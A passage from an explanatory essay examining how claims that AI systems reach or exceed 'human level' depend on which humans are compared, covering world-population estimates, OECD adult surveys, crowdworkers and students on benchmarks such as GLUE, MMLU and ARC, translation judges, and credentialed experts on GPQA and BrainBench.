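To check whether language models can make this kind of adjustment, they tested five models on an easier problem with a known answer. They told each model how one subgroup, such as the women or the pupils of one country, did on a question, and asked it to estimate the success rate of everyone who took the test. The questions came from PISA, ICAR (a free collection of reasoning tests) and TIMSS (an international school test of mathematics and science). An error of 0.03 means that the estimates were off by three percentage points on average.

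| Test | Average error of the five models | Error when the subgroup's own rate serves as the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| ICAR | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.07 |
| PISA | 0.09 to 0.11 | not given |
| TIMSS | 0.12 to 0.16 | 0.13 |

On ICAR, the models roughly halved the error. On TIMSS, the best two models were slightly more accurate than making no adjustment, and the other three were less accurate. Romero and colleagues think better models and data can plausibly improve the weak TIMSS results.

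Small errors also matter more at the difficult end of a logarithmic scale. With a base of 10, if 50% of people succeed on a question but the estimate is 46%, the question moves only from level 0.30 to 0.34. If the true share is 5% and the estimate is 1%, the same four-point error moves the question from level 1.3 to 2.0. A claim that an AI system is far above most people depends on questions like the second, where few people succeed.

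A more basic objection is that the check uses only people from the tested samples. The original ICAR sample had a mean age of 26, and most of its members were students, about three-quarters of them in the United States. The PISA and TIMSS samples consist of schoolchildren. Inferring such a group's result from part of the same group is much easier than inferring how a retired farmer in Malawi would do. No one has given these questions to a random sample of humanity, so no one knows how large the error is in extrapolating from these samples to humanity as a whole.

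Language models may not estimate worldwide success rates reliably. When Romero and colleagues asked five models for these rates on TIMSS questions, DeepSeek v3.1's estimates differed from the pupils' actual rates by 9 percentage points on average, while the other four models' estimates differed by 43 to 45 points. These differences are not errors in themselves, since the world population should do worse than children who are studying the subject. But if the models were estimating the same questions, DeepSeek's estimates must have differed from each of the other models' by at least 34 points on average, so they cannot all be right.

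The models also did worse for some countries than for others. Their estimates had a correlation of about 0.59 with the real success rates across a group of countries that included the United States, England and Australia. For a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, the correlation was 0.02, which is no better than random. Romero and colleagues attribute the difference to cultural distance from the models' training data. This is a serious weakness in a scale meant to cover the world, because most people live outside the English-speaking countries.

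Even a perfect estimate would depend on who is counted. Romero and colleagues concede that including babies and people in cognitive decline may make "human level" easier for AI to reach. If a fifth of people are too young to attempt a question and half of the rest get it right, counting everyone lowers *p* from 50% to 40%, although adults' ability is unchanged.

They reply that the choice of population matters little because it only fixes the unit, as the size of the Earth once fixed the metre. Once the scale exists, anyone can place educated adults, engineers or AI systems on it. This works for comparing an AI system with a particular group, provided the scale is accurate. But the phrase "human level" would still be misleading, because readers will take it to mean something like a capable adult.

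### The OECD's comparisons with adults

The OECD's comparison has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its figures for people come from about 250,000 adults tested in the survey's first cycle, between 2011 and 2018, but those for AI come from experts' opinions.

The survey measures literacy with 57 questions on texts such as job advertisements and web pages, and numeracy with 56 questions on topics such as budgets and graphs. The OECD places questions and people on the same scale, which it divides into levels. A person in the middle of Level 2 has about a 67% chance of answering a Level 2 question correctly, a 92% chance for a Level 1 question and a 26% chance for a Level 3 question.

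In 2021 the OECD asked 11 computer scientists whether AI could answer each question. Four specialists in mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions in September 2022. They were to imagine a research team with a year and $1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. A question counted as solvable if most of the experts who gave a definite opinion thought so. For literacy, this produced the following comparison:

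| Difficulty of literacy questions | Number of questions | Average adult answers correctly | AI could answer, according to most experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 and below | 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Level 2 | 15 | 68% | 93% |
| Level 3 | 23 | 43% | 68% |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 12 | 20% | 70% |

Overall, the experts rated AI at 80% in literacy and 66% in numeracy, compared with 50% and 57% for the average adult. A typical Level 3 adult scores 67% in literacy and 74% in numeracy.

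The OECD concluded that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. These shares come from the distribution of adults across proficiency levels. In literacy, 54% were below Level 3, 35% were at Level 3 and 10% were above it. In numeracy, 57% were below Level 3, about 31% were at Level 3 and 12% were above it.

The 90% figure is generous because it assumes that AI outscores everyone at Level 3. A system that matched a typical Level 3 adult would beat the 54% of adults below that level and perhaps half of the 35% within it, or about 72%. AI's estimated score of 80% is well above the typical Level 3 score, so the true figure is probably between 72% and 90%. The range for numeracy is wide because the estimated score falls between Levels 2 and 3, where adults are most concentrated, so a few more correct answers would put a system ahead of millions of people.

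The numeracy estimate is also weak because the experts disagreed. Five thought AI would fail most of the questions, and five thought it would answer most of them correctly. Some had pictured a separate program for each kind of problem, and others a single system for all of them. The OECD acknowledges that one vote often decided whether a question counted as solvable. The ratings also implied that AI had become worse at numeracy since a similar exercise in 2016, which the OECD calls implausible.

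The experts gave these ratings before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They expected AI to be able to answer every literacy and numeracy question by 2026. Running current models on the questions would test that forecast directly.

Adults' skills have changed as well. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports that in the latest survey round, one adult in five could understand only simple texts or solve only basic arithmetic. Where adults' skills have fallen, an AI system with an unchanged score now outperforms more of them.

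In 2025 the OECD released its beta AI Capability Indicators, which use available evidence to rate AI on nine scales covering abilities from language to robotic intelligence. More than 50 experts helped develop them. Each scale has five levels, the highest of which represents what the OECD calls full human equivalence. The OECD placed current AI at level 2 or 3 on all nine scales.

That is compatible with the earlier finding that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy. The survey comparison measures how many people a system would beat on a fixed set of reading questions, whereas the indicators describe what AI can do accurately and consistently over a much broader range of tasks. A system can therefore outscore nearly everyone on the reading test and still be far from the top of the language scale. The indicators cover more tasks but lack a clear reference group, because their levels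 describe the capabilities of AI systems and not the share of adults who have them.

The published ratings are also dated. In *From PISA to AI*, members of the project say that the levels need updating for the systems of 2025, which they planned to do in early 2026. Levels 2 and 3 are therefore a poor guide to today's best systems, although the OECD (2026) has since used the indicators to estimate how exposed different occupations are to AI.

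### Questions that untrained adults can only guess

Unlike a specialist test, the OECD's survey suits average adults because it consists of things they do, like reading a notice or checking a bill. On the invented 100-question specialist test above, a system that knew ten answers and guessed the rest would average about 32 and outscore 86% of adults. One that knew half the answers would average about 62 and outscore 90%. The second system knows five times as much but outscores only four percentage points more of the adults, because both systems outscore nearly everyone who is guessing.

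Such a lead doesn't show better reasoning either. Suppose the question is which enzyme a certain drug blocks. An adult who never studied pharmacology has nothing to reason from, however intelligent she is. A system that answers correctly has shown that it can recall a fact she was never taught.

Comparing systems with trained people is more informative than comparing them with average adults. Romero and colleagues cite an average score of about 70% for experts in the field and scores of 85% to 88% for leading models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The experts had studied the subject, so unfamiliarity with it can't explain their lower score.

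One way to separate knowledge from reasoning is to give test-takers the relevant facts. Suppose untrained adults score 25 on a specialist test and a system scores 80. On a similar test with the relevant textbook pages at hand, the adults score 60 and the system scores 82. The gap has shrunk from 55 points to 22, so most of it came from facts the adults lacked. The remaining gap might reflect reasoning, though it could also come from the adults' slower reading or unfamiliarity with the terms.

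The same problem can distort DeepMind's profile. Burnell and colleagues count specialist knowledge of medicine, law, finance and other fields as part of memory. A nurse may know a lot of medicine but no law. If the test covers many fields, nearly everyone is a layperson in most of them, so the median score is low. A language model trained on texts from every field will easily beat that median, but it may be no better than the nurse at remembering what a patient said an hour ago.

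Romero and colleagues report that, after they made their scales comparable, current AI ranks higher relative to people in knowledge than in other abilities. This result depends on their uncertain estimates for the world population, but we would expect it from systems trained on more text than anyone could read. For reasoning, average adults are a more informative reference group on questions like ICAR's verbal items, which people can solve without specialist background.

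## Crowdworkers and students

Sampling average adults properly takes the resources of a national survey. Crowdworkers and students are much cheaper and available within days, which is the main reason their scores are so often labelled "human". In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) measured human performance on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $10 for about half an hour's work, or roughly $17,000 in basic pay. Students are convenient because universities have thousands of them on site, and psychology departments often give them course credit for taking part in experiments.

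### Who the workers and students are

Crowdworkers and students are younger than adults in general. The workers in the ARC study were 18 to 77 years old, with a mean age of 39.8 and a standard deviation of 10.4. If their ages followed a bell curve, fewer than 1% would be 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults. Most undergraduates are in their late teens or early twenties.

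Both groups also tend to have more schooling than other adults. Undergraduates have all finished secondary school, and workers on American platforms have tended to hold more degrees. Literacy rises with education, so both groups might outscore a representative sample on reading tests. But low pay and poor attention can lower a platform sample's scores, and workers who secretly get answers from an AI system can raise them, so the direction of the overall error is hard to predict.

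Many studies recruit from only a few countries. One of the reading tests in SuperGLUE was open only to workers in the United States, Canada or the United Kingdom (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023, *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*). Together, those countries have about 5% of the world's population.

Researchers often narrow the pool further. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026), a test of business decisions, accepted only crowdworkers aged 23 or older with work experience, and excluded students and full-time homemakers. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, 2026), which tested how people interpret the word "they", recruited only women aged 20 to 27 because Hartmann thought young women were likely to do best. The term "crowdworker" describes how researchers found someone, so readers can infer little from it about the person's age, education or skill.

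### The human scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE (2018) and SuperGLUE (2019) are sets of English-language tests that researchers used for several years to measure progress in language understanding. Both are now saturated: the best systems score too close to the maximum to be told apart. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) recounts that systems passed the human score on GLUE within a year and had roughly matched it on SuperGLUE about a year after its release. The two benchmarks still show how much a human score depends on the way researchers produce it.

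The GLUE human score comes from *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019). For each of the nine tasks, crowdworkers practised on 20 examples and had to get at least 65% of them right to continue. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items, and the most common label counted as the human answer. The human answers scored 87.1 on average, compared with 83.9 for the best system at the time.

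The systems had far more practice than the workers. BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, trained on 364,000 examples and beat the workers at judging whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. When Nangia and Bowman trained BERT on only 1,000 examples, it did worse than the workers. Nangia and Bowman had also struggled to write short instructions that matched the answer key. Much of BERT's lead probably came from learning how the test's creators tended to label questions, which no one could learn from the 20 examples the workers saw.

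Using better-trained people also raised the standard. On a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers' majority vote scored 66.4, while an earlier panel of five linguistics PhD students had scored 71.3. A system that scored 69 would have been superhuman compared with the crowdworkers but below human level compared with the students.

*SuperGLUE* (2019) used a similar method for most of its tasks. Workers practised on up to 30 examples, and only those who scored at or above the median of all trainees could continue. Five of them then answered each of 100 test items, again with a majority vote. For other tasks, the benchmark took over human scores from earlier studies, so the meaning of "human" varied within a single benchmark. The table shows five of its tasks, with the best scores among the five leading systems that Tedeschi and colleagues listed in 2023:

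| What the task asks | How researchers produced the human score | Human score | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a word have the same sense in two sentences? | Average of individual scores on four sets of 100 items | 80.0 | 77.7 |
| Which answers to a question about a passage are correct? | Majority vote of four native speakers on the whole test | 81.8 | 89.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Majority vote of five workers on 500 items | 93.6 | 96.0 |
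| Is the answer to a question about a passage yes or no? | Majority vote of five workers on 100 items | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Which of two causes or effects is more plausible? | Majority vote of five workers on 100 items | 100.0 | 99.4 |

In most rows, the human score belongs to a panel, and a majority vote tends to beat the people who cast it, as noted earlier. If five workers each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and err independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

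10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 ≈ 0.94.

Shared mistakes can remove most of this gain. If every worker gets the same 15% of the questions wrong and about 94% of the rest right, each worker still scores 80%, but the panel scores only about 85%.

We can also estimate individual workers' accuracy from a panel's published score. The panel scored 89.0% on the yes-or-no questions. Five equally accurate workers would reach that score together if each scored about 74% and their errors were independent, or if each scored 89% and they always erred together. The strongest version of BERT that *SuperGLUE* tested scored 79.0% on this task, which the paper counts as well below human performance, but it may already have been better than a typical worker.

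The systems answered the full test, but the workers answered only a small sample of it (about 3% on the yes-or-no task), which makes their scores less certain. With 100 items, a score of 89% has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way, so the best system's 3.4-point lead could be due to which questions the workers happened to get. Even a perfect score on 100 items is compatible with a true accuracy of 97%.

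Some answers in the key were also wrong. Tedeschi and colleagues cite a passage stating that shower gel is an acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the official answer is yes. A careful reader loses a mark, while a system trained on thousands of similar items may learn patterns that lead it to the official answer.

The choice of tasks in *SuperGLUE* favoured people. *SuperGLUE* dropped three candidate tasks because BERT did better on them than the crowdworkers. On one, a paraphrase-recognition task, BERT scored 91.9% and the workers 84%. Dropping these tasks was sensible for a benchmark meant to leave room for progress, but as a result the original 18-point gap between people and the best BERT system (89.8 against 71.5) overstated the gap across language tasks in general.

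Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks give no real evidence of superhuman language understanding, but concede that the benchmarks don't show people to be better either. The concession is fair because majority voting and the choice of tasks raised the human standard, while brief training and faulty answer keys lowered it.

### Crowdworkers and estimated experts on MMLU

The contrast between groups is much larger on tests of specialist knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues introduced a benchmark known as MMLU, with 14,079 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. The paper provides two human figures, and *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a history of language-model progress, lists the scores of later systems:

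| Person or system | Score | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 34.5% | Unspecialised people on Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | 43.9% | Model test |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 86.4% | Model test |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 88.7% | Model test |
| Experts | 89.8% | Estimate from exam results and educated guesses |
| o1 (December 2024) | 91.8% | Model test |

GPT-3 scored higher than the crowdworkers, but no model in the table passed the expert figure until o1, more than four years later. Someone could therefore have claimed superhuman knowledge at either date, depending on which group they compared the models with.

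The crowdworkers' 34.5% mostly reflects guessing. If they guessed at random whenever they didn't know an answer, they knew about 13% of the answers, because 13% plus a quarter of the remaining 87% is roughly 34.5%. As with the specialist test described earlier, beating people who never studied a subject is weak evidence of how well a system knows it.

The expert figure has the opposite problem, because no group of experts took the test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of 95th-percentile test-takers on the exams the questions came from, such as about 87% for the US medical licensing exams, and made an educated guess where they had no such data. The resulting 89.8% describes an imaginary committee with a very strong test-taker for each subject. A real doctor might match it in medicine but do little better than a crowdworker in law, so a system could outscore every person on the whole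 test and still fall short of the "expert" level.

o1's lead over this estimate is only two points, which is too small to mean much when part of the estimate is guesswork. The systems may also have seen some of the questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found much of the wording together with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. They estimate that this inflates scores by about four points, but their formula relies on an assumed effect size. Some of their model results are also implausible, such as 29% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on a sample of questions. Their web search is better evidence that the questions are public than that any model memorised them.

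MMLU is now saturated too. The milestones for 2026 in *From BERT to Frontier Agents* use a software-engineering benchmark instead.

Students can be the wrong group for the same reason as crowdworkers. *MMWorld* (2024), a benchmark of questions about videos from several disciplines, reports that students hired on campus did no better than the models GPT-4V and Gemini Pro. The paper explains that most of the students were not experts and that the questions often required specialist knowledge.

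### Who judges a translation

On the benchmarks discussed so far, people's answers were graded against an answer key. Translation has no complete answer key because a sentence can have many good translations. Automatic measures compare a system's output with a reference translation, but Tedeschi and colleagues note that people do not always prefer the system that scores higher. Claims about translation therefore involve both the people who translate and the people who judge the translations.

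In 2018, Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft claimed in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that their system had matched professional translators. They also reported that it was significantly better than non-professional, crowdsourced translations, so the result depended on which translators the system was compared with. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the translations one sentence at a time. Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of the human and machine translations.

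This definition makes parity easier to reach when the judges are less perceptive. Suppose skilled judges prefer the human translation for 60% of sentences. Less skilled judges who can tell the difference only half the time, and otherwise pick at random, would prefer it for 55%. In a test with 200 sentences, 60% is 2.8 standard errors from an even split, which is a significant difference, but 55% is only 1.4 standard errors away, which is not. The skilled judges would therefore find the human translator better, while the less skilled judges would declare parity from the same translations.

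Two groups of researchers re-examined the claim later that year. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the human and machine versions. The translators had no clear preference about which version conveyed the meaning better when they saw isolated sentences, but they preferred the human version when they saw whole articles. Some errors, such as translating the same company's name in two different ways, are visible only when sentences are read together.

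In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did and were better at telling human from machine translations. They also noted that half of the Chinese sentences in the test were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler, which can make it easier for the system to translate. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the researchers found evidence that the system had not reached parity.

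The same disagreement appeared with newer systems. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues gave professional translators the full documents and had them mark individual errors in translations from a 2020 competition. The professionals ranked the systems very differently than the competition's crowdworkers had, and they clearly preferred human translations to machine ones.

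These studies refute the claim that the systems they tested matched professional translators. They don't show how the language models of 2026 compare, since those are much stronger translators. But relying on untrained judges is still a problem, and may become a bigger one, because the remaining errors become harder for them to notice as translations improve.

### What Western samples do to "human-like"

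Psychologists have argued about unrepresentative samples for much longer than AI researchers have. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan argued that psychology had drawn conclusions about human nature mainly from people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. American undergraduates were the most common participants, and on many measures they were unusual. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads make two equal lines look different in length. American undergraduates are among the people most susceptible to it, while San foragers in the Kalahari Desert are barely affected. Whether a vision system that makes the undergraduates' error counts as "human-like" therefore depends on which group it is compared with.

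Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied this objection to AI in *Which Humans?* They compared answers from OpenAI's GPT models with survey responses from people in dozens of countries. The models' answers most resembled those of people in WEIRD societies, and the similarity fell as a country's cultural distance from the United States increased, with a correlation of −0.70.

The result suggests that many claims of human-like behaviour are somewhat circular. Developers train models on text in which English and Western writers are heavily represented, and researchers then compare the models with American or British crowdworkers. Close agreement may show only that the training text and the sample came from similar people. The correlation doesn't prove that culture is the cause, since countries also differ in schooling, wealth and internet use, but it does show that a match with one country's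 crowdworkers is weak evidence about people elsewhere.

The objection matters less for claims about tasks with objectively correct answers. An equation has the same solution in every country, although the share of people who could solve it varies. When the claim is that a system behaves like a human, people's answers are the standard, so changing the sample can change what counts as a correct result.

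In a recent study of business decisions by Kawarada and colleagues, seven crowdworkers and a range of language models each chose whether to follow a company rule, break it or refer the matter to a superior in 1,200 scenarios. The models' choices often resembled the workers', but when breaking the rule would bring a personal benefit such as a bonus, the workers were susceptible to temptation while the models strongly tended to follow the rule. This gap might have been smaller with a sample of compliance officers, and larger if the people had faced a real bonus.

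### When workers or students are the right comparison

Crowdworkers are the right reference group when an AI system would take over work that they now do, such as labelling data. If a company pays five workers per item and uses the majority answer, it should compare the system's accuracy with that of the majority answer. If it pays one worker per item, it should use the average accuracy of individual workers.

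Hartmann made this kind of comparison for research assistants in linguistics. The task was to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, an unspecified person or one particular person.

| Annotators | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who reported skills in English language | 68.5% |
| Crowdworkers without such skills | 69.0% |
| Linguistics students | 80.8% |
| Majority vote of the students and the self-reported experts | 86.2% |
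| Best AI system (Kimi K3) | 94.5% |
| Best student | 95.7% |

The workers' self-reported expertise made no difference, which is a reason not to treat such self-reports as credentials. The students did better than the crowdworkers, even though only the crowdworkers were native speakers. But there were only seven students, and their lead was not statistically significant. The best student's score is based on fewer than 50 comments, so her narrow lead over Kimi K3 is weak evidence that she would stay ahead on a longer test.

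The self-reported experts cost $40.98 per 100 labels, but Hartmann discarded the work of 23 of the 41 because of its quality, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable labels. The students cost $68.75, so they were cheaper even though the experts' advertised price was lower.

Annotators can also reveal flaws in the instructions, which measures of accuracy and cost don't capture. The instructions classed "everyone" as plural, but many participants labelled it differently because the rest of the instructions seemed to imply another answer. The answer key counted these labels as errors, but the participants' comments led Hartmann to revise the categories. A system that follows flawed instructions exactly scores higher but doesn't help researchers find the flaw.

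A convenience sample is also good enough to show that people can do something at all. In the ARC study, the average success rate on the 400 harder puzzles was 64.2% after three attempts, but 98.8% of them were solved by at least one person. This supports the claim that ordinary people can solve nearly all of the puzzles, however unrepresentative the workers were, but it does not show that any one person could solve them all. About ten people tried each puzzle, so even if only a fifth of workers could solve a given puzzle, there would be an 89% chance that at least one of the ten succeeded.

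The comparison between current systems and humans depends on which of the two figures is used. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that this model solved 97.5% of the hidden puzzles in the same benchmark. That is far above the average worker's success rate on the public puzzles, and about equal to the rate at which at least one of ten workers succeeds.

Students are the right reference group when the claim is about students. If a university wants to know whether its take-home exams still distinguish students who studied from those who used a chatbot to answer them, it should compare the chatbot's scores on those exams with its own students' scores. The scores of average adults or professors would be irrelevant.

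## Credentialed experts

Claims about specialist work require a comparison with specialists, whom researchers usually identify by their credentials. Credentials are one of three tests of expertise, along with experience and measured skill at the task. Recruiters can check credentials and experience from a CV, but measuring skill requires an exam, so most studies assume that people with the right credentials and experience are also skilled at the task.

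### Credential, experience and measured skill

Training, experience and measured skill do not always go together in face recognition. Passport officers have years of experience in comparing faces with photographs, but *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023) cites evidence that their error rates are similar to the average person's, which are between 20% and 30% for unfamiliar faces. The face-matching study described earlier included forensic examiners, who have training and experience, and super-recognisers, who qualify by measured skill alone.

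Towler and colleagues compared both kinds of specialist on several tests:

| Test | Untrained comparison group | Forensic examiners | Super-recognisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult pairs showing face and body | 82% | 90% | 97% |
| Finding a match in a list of candidates | 46% | 69% | 76% |
| International proficiency test for forensic staff | 76% | 91% | 88% |

None of the differences between examiners and super-recognisers was statistically significant, but only seven super-recognisers took the first two tests. The published statistics for the first test imply a 95% confidence interval from about 2 points worse than examiners to 16 points better for super-recognisers. The result is still good evidence that people without forensic training can match those who have it.

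The examiners' advantage over students also depended on time. On another test, they did better than students with 30 seconds per pair, but not with two seconds. On the proficiency test, they reported spending 8.7 hours on 20 comparisons, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. An AI developer who gave examiners a quick online test would get a low "expert" score from people who do much better at their normal pace.

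A credential can also certify something that accuracy does not measure. Many of the super-recognisers' errors on the proficiency test were confident claims that two different people were the same person, an error that can lead to a wrongful conviction. The examiners made no such errors. They also agreed with one another more. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang et al., 2022) reports an average of 0.48 between pairs of examiners and 0.26 between pairs of super-recognisers. A system that is as accurate as examiners may therefore be a poor substitute for them in court.

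Even a credential and experience in the right field do not guarantee skill at a new task. *DeepFact* (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in research reports written by AI systems. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper as first author in the field, proposed the research questions, and chosen the three reports they felt most confident about. They knew that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. They were right on only 60.8% of the claims whose correct labels the researchers had established. Checking dozens of claims against the literature in limited time is a different skill from doing research.

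### The four expert scores on GPQA

The best-known expert score in AI comes from GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Rein, Hou and colleagues (2023) recruited 61 freelancers who held PhDs or were working towards them. One specialist wrote each question and a second in the same field tried to answer it. The writer could then revise the question before a third specialist tried it. Three people with similar training in a different field then tried it with access to the web but not to AI assistants. The freelancers earned bonuses for correct answers, and writers earned them for questions that specialists but not outsiders could answer.

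*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses GPQA to study AI reasoning, gives the outsiders' score as 34%, after an average of more than 30 minutes on each question. Guessing would give 25%. The specialists scored 65%, but at least three other figures for experts are in circulation:

| Who answered | Which questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists recruited for GPQA | The full pool of 546 | 65% |
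| The same people, not counting clear mistakes they recognised afterwards | The full pool | 74% |
| The same people | The 198 in GPQA Diamond | about 81% |
| PhD holders recruited later by OpenAI | GPQA Diamond | 69.7% |

The 74% figure gives people credit for questions they got wrong through a slip. That makes sense for estimating how many questions have a sound answer, but it is too generous for comparisons with AI, since nobody removes a system's slips from its score. (*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* attributes the adjustment to flawed questions, but the original paper refers to the experts' own mistakes.)

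The Diamond figure of 81% is too high for a different reason. Rein and colleagues built this subset from questions that both specialists had answered correctly and most outsiders had got wrong. They also admitted some questions that one specialist had missed, if that specialist then accepted the question writer's explanation, which is why the score is not 100%. The same answers were used to choose the questions and to grade the people. Suppose every expert has a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, and we keep only the questions that two experts both got right. Those two now have a perfect score, but a third expert would still score about 70%. The same effect lowers the outsiders' score on Diamond to about 22%, which is worse than guessing.

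A fair human score on Diamond therefore requires testing new people. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its o1 model, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the questions and that o1 was the first model to beat them. It does not state how many experts took part, how long they had, or whether they could use the web. The score usually quoted for them is 69.7%. OpenAI later gave the expert baseline at GPQA's 2023 release as 70%, which is closer to the result of its own retest than to the 65% in the original paper.

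o1 scored 77.3%, a lead of about 15 questions out of 198. Its score was 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI published no separate expert scores for the three subjects. If the experts had scored 69.7% in each, o1 would have been 23 points better than the physicists, about equal to the biologists and five points worse than the chemists. OpenAI was careful about the wider meaning of the result, writing that it did not make o1 more capable than a PhD "in all respects".

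The lead is much larger now. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best score on 1 September 2026, at 95.45%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol at 95.20% and Grok 4.6 at 94.70%. The top score is equivalent to nine wrong answers. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models, and Epoch AI's *rip classic benchmarks* calls it saturated.

Some of those nine may have a wrong answer in the key. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an estimate that between 74% and 100% of Diamond's official answers are correct, and suggests that the lower limit is too pessimistic because OpenAI's o3 had matched 87.7% of them. Today's scores strengthen that argument, although a model could also match a wrong answer if the key was in its training data. A few bad questions can't explain a lead of about 25 points over the retested experts, so current systems answer this kind of question better than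 the PhD holders whom OpenAI tested.

### Experts outside their specialty

A doctorate in one science is little help with questions from another. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026), a post on a chemistry blog, argues that beating the experts' score of 69.7% is therefore not superhuman. The post assumes that each expert answered equal numbers of questions from all three sciences and got every question in their own field right, and calculates that they scored about 55% in the other two.

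GPQA's data suggest that this assumption is wrong. In the original study, scientists answering questions outside their field scored 34%, not 55%. If OpenAI's experts had done no better than that in two of the three subjects, their average could not have passed 56% even with perfect scores in the third. They scored 69.7%, which suggests that they answered mostly in their own fields, although OpenAI has not said so.

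The objection still matters because a field like chemistry contains many specialties. *ChemExplain* (2026) gave the same 600 questions to eight chemists, who averaged 73.3%, with the lowest at 68.3%. One of the eight scored 94.1% on the questions in his own specialty. A system that scored 85% in every specialty would therefore beat the average chemist by about 12 points overall but trail this chemist by about nine on those questions.

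The chemists' errors were mostly individual gaps in knowledge rather than shared misconceptions. On the 414 questions that two or three of them got wrong, those who erred chose different wrong answers in 77.5% of cases. At least five of the eight chemists picked the official answer on 94.0% of all questions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made 140 errors. If it answered the same 600 questions, it would have scored about 77%, slightly above the average chemist. But 125 of its errors were on questions that most of the chemists answered correctly.

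Which score to use depends on how people would do the work. If a company gives every chemistry question to whichever chemist is free, the 73.3% average is a fair standard. If it sends each question to a specialist, the standard is closer to 94%. A test that covers a whole discipline and reports one average per person measures only the first arrangement, and understates expert performance under the second.

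### Neuroscientists on BrainBench

Recruiting the right specialists is even harder when nobody yet knows the answers to the questions. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* abstracts. Each item shows two versions of an abstract, one real and one with the main result changed, for example from an increase to a decrease. Test-takers pick the real one, so guessing gives 50%.

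They recruited 202 people through social media and an email newsletter, and kept 171 after removing those who failed attention checks, never used the rating scales or admitted to cheating. The group had an average of 10.1 years of experience in neuroscience:

| Position | People |
|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 51 |
| Faculty and academic staff | 43 |
| Postdoctoral researchers | 43 |
| Predoctoral students | 18 |
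| Research scientists | 12 |
| Other | 4 |

At least 69 of the 171 "experts" (40%) were still students. Whether they count as experts depends on the test of expertise. They have no doctorate, but many doctoral students read more new papers in their area than a professor does.

The neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, and 15 language models averaged 81.4%. Every model beat the human average. These were small systems by today's standards, including 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Luo and colleagues calculated which version of each abstract a model assigned the higher probability and counted that as its choice, rather than asking the model for an answer. They also looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts, and found none.

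To see whether better experts would close the gap, Luo and colleagues kept only the answers in the top 20% for self-rated expertise on each item. Accuracy rose to 66.2%, still 15 points below the models. This check is useful but limited, because participants' opinions of their own expertise may not match their skill, and few answers were left. Each participant judged six of the 200 items that human experts had written, which comes to about five answers per item, so the top fifth is about one answer per item. A score based on some 200 answers has a margin of error of about 6.5 points either way. The data are therefore too few to show whether expertise helps a little, a lot or not at all, but they make it unlikely that the most expert participants were as accurate as the models.

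BrainBench also cannot show how many of the neuroscientists the models outperformed, because each person answered only six such items. Someone whose true accuracy was 63.4% would have about a 29% chance of getting at least five out of six right, and so of appearing to beat the models. The result compares the models with the group's average but does not give them a reliable percentile.

### Scientists on SciPredict

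Both models and experts did worse on a newer test. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Only 40% of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a number or a free-form prediction. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, scored between 14% and 26% without web search, while human experts scored about 20%.

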